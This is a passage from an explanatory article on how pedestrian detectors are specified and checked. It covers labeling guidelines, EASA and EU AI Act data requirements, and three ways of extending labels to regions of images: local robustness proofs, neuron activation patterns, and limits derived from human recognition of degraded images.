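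The concept paper lists labeling errors among the disturbances that can make training unstable, and companies should analyze how stable their training is. An engineer could do this by deleting 3% of the labeled boxes at random, retraining the network and comparing the two versions. The paper sets no general limit on how much the two versions may differ, and companies define acceptable levels themselves, depending on the use.

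Issue 02 is still the latest final version. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which also covers other AI techniques and more highly automated systems, and took comments on it until August 12, 2026.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes special duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 10, their management of training, validation and testing data must cover steps such as annotation and labeling. They must also formulate their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure and represent. For a pedestrian detector, this comes close to requiring the provider to explain what the label "pedestrian" means.

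Article 10 also requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. If a provider's guideline excludes wheelchair users, the data would probably be incomplete for a system meant to protect everyone at a crossing, even if annotators followed the guideline correctly.

Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to include, where relevant, the origin of the data, how the provider selected it, and the labeling procedures. The Act sets requirements for labeled data, and the description of the labeling is part of the evidence. An annotation guideline would be an obvious document to include, although Annex IV doesn't mention guidelines by name. Since the documentation is for authorities and assessors, outside researchers may still have only the labels to work from.

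These provisions do not apply directly to detectors in type-approved cars, meaning car models that an authority has approved for sale in the EU. The Act lists vehicle type-approval law in Section B of its Annex I, and Article 10 is not among the few articles that apply to products under that section. Instead, Articles 107 and 109 amend the laws on vehicle approval and vehicle safety. They require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further rules under those laws for AI safety components. Article 10 can therefore affect a car maker's obligations, but only through those rules.

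The process has already begun for aviation, which is in the same section of Annex I. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements.

Article 10 could apply directly to a pedestrian detector that is not part of a car. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A camera system that keeps a traffic light red for cars while someone is still crossing might qualify.

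The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The traffic-light system would have to comply from the earlier date. Neither date is a deadline for the Commission to adopt labeling rules for type-approved cars.

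### Decisions left to the developer

Suppose two annotators disagree about whether a woman sitting on a café chair at the curb counts as a pedestrian. The rule that every pedestrian must be correctly labeled doesn't settle this. A company that follows ISO/IEC 5259 will have made someone responsible for data quality, but that person may know little about braking. None of the texts specifies whether the head of annotation, the safety engineer or the customer should decide.

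Neither the safety standards nor the EU AI Act sets an acceptable amount of disagreement in labeling. Paterson and colleagues write that a requirement for accurate data should limit how much labeling may vary, but their stop-sign example relies on training the annotators and checking a random sample of boxes, with no sample size or pass mark given. EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask how a company labeled its data, but doesn't specify which answers would be acceptable. The AI Act's phrase "to the best extent possible" sets no error rate. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system, notes that the details of AMLAS and ISO 21448 "must be chiseled out for each specific case".

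Leaving these numbers open makes sense because a program that counts shoppers can tolerate more labeling errors than one that controls brakes. But it also means two suppliers can follow the same standard and deliver detectors built on different definitions of a pedestrian. An assessor who checks only that each supplier has a guideline and follows it won't notice the difference.

A company can derive a limit on disagreement between annotators from the limit on misses. Suppose a detector may miss at most 1% of pedestrians. One annotator labels 980 people in the test images, and another labels the same 980 plus 20 doubtful figures. A detector that finds exactly the 980 misses 0% by the first set of labels and 2% by the second, so whether it passes depends on who labeled the images. For the test to be useful, either the share of doubtful figures has to be well below 1%, or someone with authority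 has to decide which of them count.

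## Extending a label from one image to a region of images

Each label applies to one image, so a larger test set still covers only individual images. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to extend a label to a region of images, so that they can prove or test a property of the entire region. They have defined these regions by distance in pixel values, by the states of a network's neurons, and by how well people still recognize the object.

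Most of this work concerns classifiers, which assign one class to a whole image. Much of it uses MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits.

### A fixed distance around one image

Local robustness is the property that a network's output stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given input. Let F_i(x) be the network's score for class i on image x. A network is locally robust around an image x with label i if

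for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and every other class j, F_i(x′) > F_j(x′).

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ measures the largest change to any pixel value. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white and ε is 0.05, each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to 5% of the full range, independently of the others.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the score for "pedestrian" exceeds the score for "other" by 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5. For the image (0.6, 0.4), this lead is 0.5. Changing each pixel by up to ε can reduce the lead by at most 2ε + 3ε, which is 0.25 if ε is 0.05. The lead therefore stays positive, and this one calculation proves that the answer is "pedestrian" for all of the infinitely many images within that range.

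Real networks are harder to analyze because their neurons switch on and off. A common type of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A verification program first calculates a cautious lower bound on the lead. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program picks a neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and tries again for each. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, found a faster way to search these cases that cut the average time by 17–30% on 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a nuScenes image has about 1,400 times as many.

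Within its region, such a proof is stronger than any test, because it guarantees that neither camera noise nor deliberate manipulation can change the answer without altering some pixel by more than ε. But it doesn't establish that the answer is right. Ren and colleagues take i to be the class that the network assigned to x, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) also compares the network only with its own output. If a network mistakes a woman for a lamp post, the proof shows that it will keep making the mistake under small changes to the image. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust by this definition.

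Using the annotator's label for i solves this problem, but that one judgment then has to hold for the whole region. Someone also has to choose which images to put regions around. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), most attempts to specify a network's correctness depend on the inputs it will encounter in operation. Engineers have no formula for that set of inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers often settle for regions around the images in a test set, so the choice of test images also determines where the proofs apply.

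### Permitted changes that alter what people see

Local robustness requires the network to give the same answer throughout the region, which is correct only if every image in the region shows the same thing. Suppose a man in a dark coat at dusk has a brightness of 0.10 and the road behind him 0.14. With an ε of 0.05, the region includes an image in which every pixel of the man matches the road. The network must still report a pedestrian in that image, even though it shows only an empty road.

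Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this happens with networks whose robustness other researchers had proved. They altered MNIST digits without exceeding a set change per pixel, trying to turn each into a different digit. A program made some of the changes by looking for the most similar image of another digit. One of the researchers made others by hand in an image editor. Forty people then each classified 100 images, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new digit:

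| Who altered the image | Largest change per pixel | Images that became a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.3 | 21% |
| Researcher | 0.3 | 26% |
| Program | 0.4 | 37% |
| Researcher | 0.4 | 88% |

One of the tested networks came with a proof that, for at least 87% of the test images, it would return the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the program had altered by that amount, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time, as expected if it had kept the old label for all of them, since 88% had become different digits. The proof is mathematically correct, but it shows that the network has a property people wouldn't want it to have.

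Training for robustness can make this problem worse. When changes of up to 0.3 had turned an image into a different digit, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size never did. There were few such images, but every robust network that Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse than the ordinary one.

A smaller ε avoids many of these cases. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which anyone had trained networks to withstand such large changes. People usually use much smaller regions for photographs. But a small ε also excludes harmless changes. If the sun comes out and every pixel becomes 0.1 brighter, the new image lies outside a region with an ε of 0.05, although anyone can still see the pedestrian.

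Measuring distance differently doesn't solve the problem either. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. In a gray image of 1600 by 900 pixels, a pedestrian 60 meters away might cover 30 by 12 pixels. Painting over him, with a change of 0.5 in each of those pixels, gives a distance of

√(360 × 0.5²) ≈ 9.5.

Changing every pixel in the image by 0.008, which hardly anyone would notice, gives

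√(1,440,000 × 0.008²) = 9.6.

By this measure, removing the pedestrian changes the image slightly less than adding invisible noise does. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same problem must arise in any dataset with small objects.

They also prove that finding a suitable distance is as hard as the original task. A suitable distance would place each image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and just one labeled example per class, a program could classify any new image correctly by returning the label of the nearest example. Anyone who could write down the distance could therefore write down the missing condition on pixels for "pedestrian".

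### Regions defined by neurons

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call the usual practice "data as specification" and object that its regions are too small. In the 2021 round of an annual competition for verification programs, the largest ε for MNIST was 0.05. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by considerably more than that in at least one pixel. Proofs for regions of this size around every training image would therefore not cover any of the test images.

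The distance measure explains much of this. If someone writes the same "1" a pixel further to the right, some pixels at the edge of the stroke change from black to white, and the distance between the two images is close to its maximum of 1. Simply enlarging the regions doesn't help, because they soon include images that the network gets wrong. Geng and colleagues found that the network classified an image of a "1" as an "8" after it was altered by a distance of at most 0.2.

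They therefore define the region by what happens inside the network. A neural activation pattern is a list of neurons that must be on and neurons that must be off. To find the pattern for a class, a program runs all training images with that label through the network and counts how often each neuron is on. It then applies a threshold δ:

- if a neuron is on for at least a share δ of the images, the pattern requires it to be on;
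- if a neuron is on for at most a share 1 − δ, the pattern requires it to be off;
- otherwise the pattern ignores the neuron.

Suppose there are 200 images of the digit 1 and δ is 0.99. The pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for 199 of those images, and off if it is on for only one. It places no requirement on a neuron that is on for 150. A verification program then tries to prove that the network returns "1" for every possible image that follows the pattern, however far it is from any training image.

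A lower δ makes the pattern stricter, because more neurons meet the threshold and an image has to match all of them. The table shows the effect on the 1,135 test images of the digit 1:

| δ | Images of "1" that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At a δ of 0.99, the verification program completed the proof, which covers 959 test images, or 84% of those for the digit 1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern could serve "to some extent" as a definition of the digit 1 that a machine can check. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow their patterns at the same δ. They also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two different digits at this δ, though an image can when δ is 1.

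Results for photographs are more modest. Geng and colleagues tested seven CIFAR-10 images around which the network was known not to be robust, limiting the region around each by both distance and pattern. With a δ of 0.9, they proved the network robust around three of the seven at an ε of 0.12, ten times the smallest value they tried. Each proof covered only images that also follow the pattern and ruled out only one wrong class.

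### Smaller patterns and larger regions

A pattern can contain neurons that are unnecessary for the proof. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds them by removing one neuron at a time and trying the proof again. If the proof fails, the program puts the neuron back. The resulting pattern has fewer conditions to meet, so more images follow it.

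For an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons, the results for three digits were:

| Digit | Neurons in the original pattern | Neurons after removal | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

By comparison, regions with an ε of 0.2 around labeled images covered none of the test images. The starting figure of 70% for the digit 1 is lower than the 84% in the 2022 paper, although both used a δ of 0.99 and networks from the same competition. A pattern's coverage may therefore depend on details that the main figures leave out.

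Removing neurons one by one took 745 attempted proofs for the digit 1. A faster method, which removes random groups of neurons, needed only 27, but its pattern covered about 94% of the test images. Neither method was practical for VGG-19, an older network that classifies photographs, because current programs couldn't verify patterns in a network that large. The researchers instead estimated which neurons mattered and generated 100 misleading variants of each image they selected. None of the variants matched the patterns. This is encouraging, but a different attack might still find an image that matches a pattern and is misclassified.

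### A network judged by its own neurons

A proof about an activation pattern shows that the network returns "1" whenever certain neurons are in a given pattern of on and off states, but it doesn't show that a person would see a "1" in every image that produces that pattern. The region of such images can extend far beyond the labeled ones, and nobody has looked at most of it.

The problem is more serious if the network has learned the wrong thing, like the toy detector that relied entirely on whether a figure was on a sidewalk or crossing. The neurons that respond to sidewalks and crossings will be on for every pedestrian in the training images, so the pattern will require this. The proof may succeed, and nearly all test images from the same streets may match the pattern, but an image of an empty sidewalk might match it too.

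Geng and colleagues faced a related question when an image labeled "7" followed a pattern for "1". They blame the data, since this image and others like it also look ambiguous or mislabeled to people. They may well be right, but they had to look at the image to decide, because the pattern alone can't show whether the annotator or the network made the mistake.

A pattern also applies to only one network. If the supplier in the earlier contract retrains its detector, neuron 212 may respond to something different, and the old pattern no longer means anything. A car maker also can't put a pattern in a contract before the detector exists. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) presents an alternative called SpecTRA, which derives specifications from existing algorithms for the same task. Engineers can apply these specifications to other networks and check them against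 their knowledge of the field. This works for tasks such as controlling network traffic, where engineers had written good algorithms before anyone trained a neural network, but they have no such algorithm for recognizing pedestrians.

Making patterns readable would at least let people inspect them. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) extracts logical rules from a network's internal activity and aims to work on modern networks, whereas many earlier methods worked only on very small ones. If a rule for "pedestrian" required a sidewalk, an engineer could object, but she would be judging the network by her own idea of a pedestrian, which the pattern doesn't supply.

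Patterns may be more useful as an alarm than as a specification. If a new image doesn't follow the pattern for the class the network assigns it, the network is processing it differently from most labeled examples of that class. The car could then slow down or rely more on another sensor. This use doesn't require assuming that the pattern defines a pedestrian.

### Degrading images until people fail

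People can recognize a car through frost on a windshield even though the frost changes nearly every pixel. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measure how far they can degrade an image before people start to fail to recognize what it shows, and require the network to perform reliably up to that point.

The first step is to define a scale for degradation that works for frost, blur and noise alike. The measure of visual change, Δ, is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image. Otherwise, Δ is 1 minus a standard score for how much of the visual information survives, so a Δ close to 1 means that little survives.

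Their two types of requirement use different limits on Δ:

*Correctness-preservation:* accuracy on images degraded by Δ ≤ t_c must be at least as high as accuracy on the original images.

*Prediction-preservation* requires that, when an image is degraded by Δ ≤ t_p, the network keeps its original prediction at least as often as it does under the smallest changes.

The first type requires correct labels for the images. The second, like the rule about mirrored images, works without them.

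In a small example from the paper, a network meets the first requirement but fails the second. It classifies one of three photographs correctly and two of six brightened versions, so its accuracy hasn't fallen and it meets the first. It keeps its original answer for all three of the slightly brightened images but for only five of the six overall, so it fails the second. Neither requirement sets a minimum level of accuracy. This network passes the first despite being wrong two times out of three, and a network that always gives the same answer can pass the second.

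To find the limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and had to decide whether it showed a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of degradation on ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 pairs of original and degraded images for each kind. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 80,000 answers. The limit for each kind of degradation is the value of Δ at which people's performance fell significantly. The table shows six of the eight:

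| Degradation | Limit for accuracy (t_c) | Limit for unchanged answers (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Image compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Color shifts | 0.48 | 0.48 |

As image contrast changed, people began to change their answers long before their accuracy fell. This can happen if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

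None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this is weaker evidence against them than it sounds. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. The estimate was so uncertain that the network could have passed only by scoring about a percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which was impossible because it already scored 99.5% on the originals. Some of the larger drops are more convincing, such as one network's fall from 99.4% to 91.3% on CIFAR-10 images when the contrast changed within the range that people tolerate.

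*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) tested the full range of visible degradation and concluded that earlier tests had underestimated the gap between people and networks, especially for blur. It also found groups of degradations that affect people in similar ways, so experiments could measure one member of each group instead of all of them.

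### Human sight as the standard

The best argument for using human performance to set the limits is that roads, signs and traffic rules already assume drivers who can see. If a driver would recognize a pedestrian through light frost, it is hard to defend a car that doesn't. These limits also come from measurements, whereas engineers often choose ε because a competition used it.

However, a car missing a pedestrian is still dangerous when a person would have missed him too. A requirement based on human performance sets no standard for images people can't read, even though a pedestrian may be on the road. On an unlit street, a driver might see a man in dark clothes too late to stop. A car with lidar could detect him earlier, and would have to under a requirement derived from stopping distance. Human performance is therefore better as a minimum for images people can read than as a complete requirement.

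The limits also depend on what the participants had to do. Hu and colleagues showed each image for a fifth of a second to make the comparison with networks fair. Drivers usually have longer and can see a person move, so they might tolerate more degradation than the participants did. But they also have to find pedestrians in a crowded scene, which is harder than deciding whether a photograph shows a car.

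The size of the object also matters, because a blur that leaves a large car recognizable can erase a pedestrian who is 30 pixels tall. Hu and colleagues restrict their limits to images of the same kind as those in the experiment, which is consistent with their results. The accuracy limit for frost was 0.84 for ImageNet photographs but 0.61 for the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures. A car company would have to repeat the experiment with street scenes, separately for near and distant pedestrians.

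Hu and colleagues argue that collecting people's responses to degraded images takes little time compared with labeling. They estimate 1,000 seconds for 5,000 glances at degraded images, against 600,000 seconds for labeling 100,000 training images three times each. But the 1,000 seconds include only the time the images were visible, not the time participants took to answer, and cover only one kind of degradation.

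### What each method needs from annotators

All three methods reduce the number of images that people have to label, but they still depend on human judgment:

| | Local robustness | Activation patterns | Human performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | images within a distance ε of a labeled image | images that put certain neurons in the required states | versions of an image degraded up to a measured limit |
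| Method of checking | proof | proof, so far for small networks | test on a sample |
| Needed from people | a correct label for the central image | labels for the training images of each class | recognition experiments, plus labels if the test measures accuracy |
| Main assumption | the object stays the same throughout the region | the neurons respond to what makes the object a member of its class | the limit suits the objects and conditions on the road |

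A single wrong label does the most harm under local robustness, because the property then requires the wrong answer throughout the region. Activation patterns tolerate scattered mistakes, since a δ of 0.99 allows 1% of the images to differ from the rest in whether a given neuron is active. The patterns don't correct a mistake that all annotators share, such as leaving out wheelchair users.

Only the experiments with human performance routinely ask people about altered images. For local robustness, engineers could have annotators look at images near the edge of a region before anyone tries to prove the property. Where people disagree, a distribution of their answers would be more informative than a single label. But random samples from the edge would nearly always look like the original with some noise added. At a limit of 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit in 37% of the images with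 a program and in 88% by hand. Annotators would therefore have to try to change what the image shows, not only label the images they receive.
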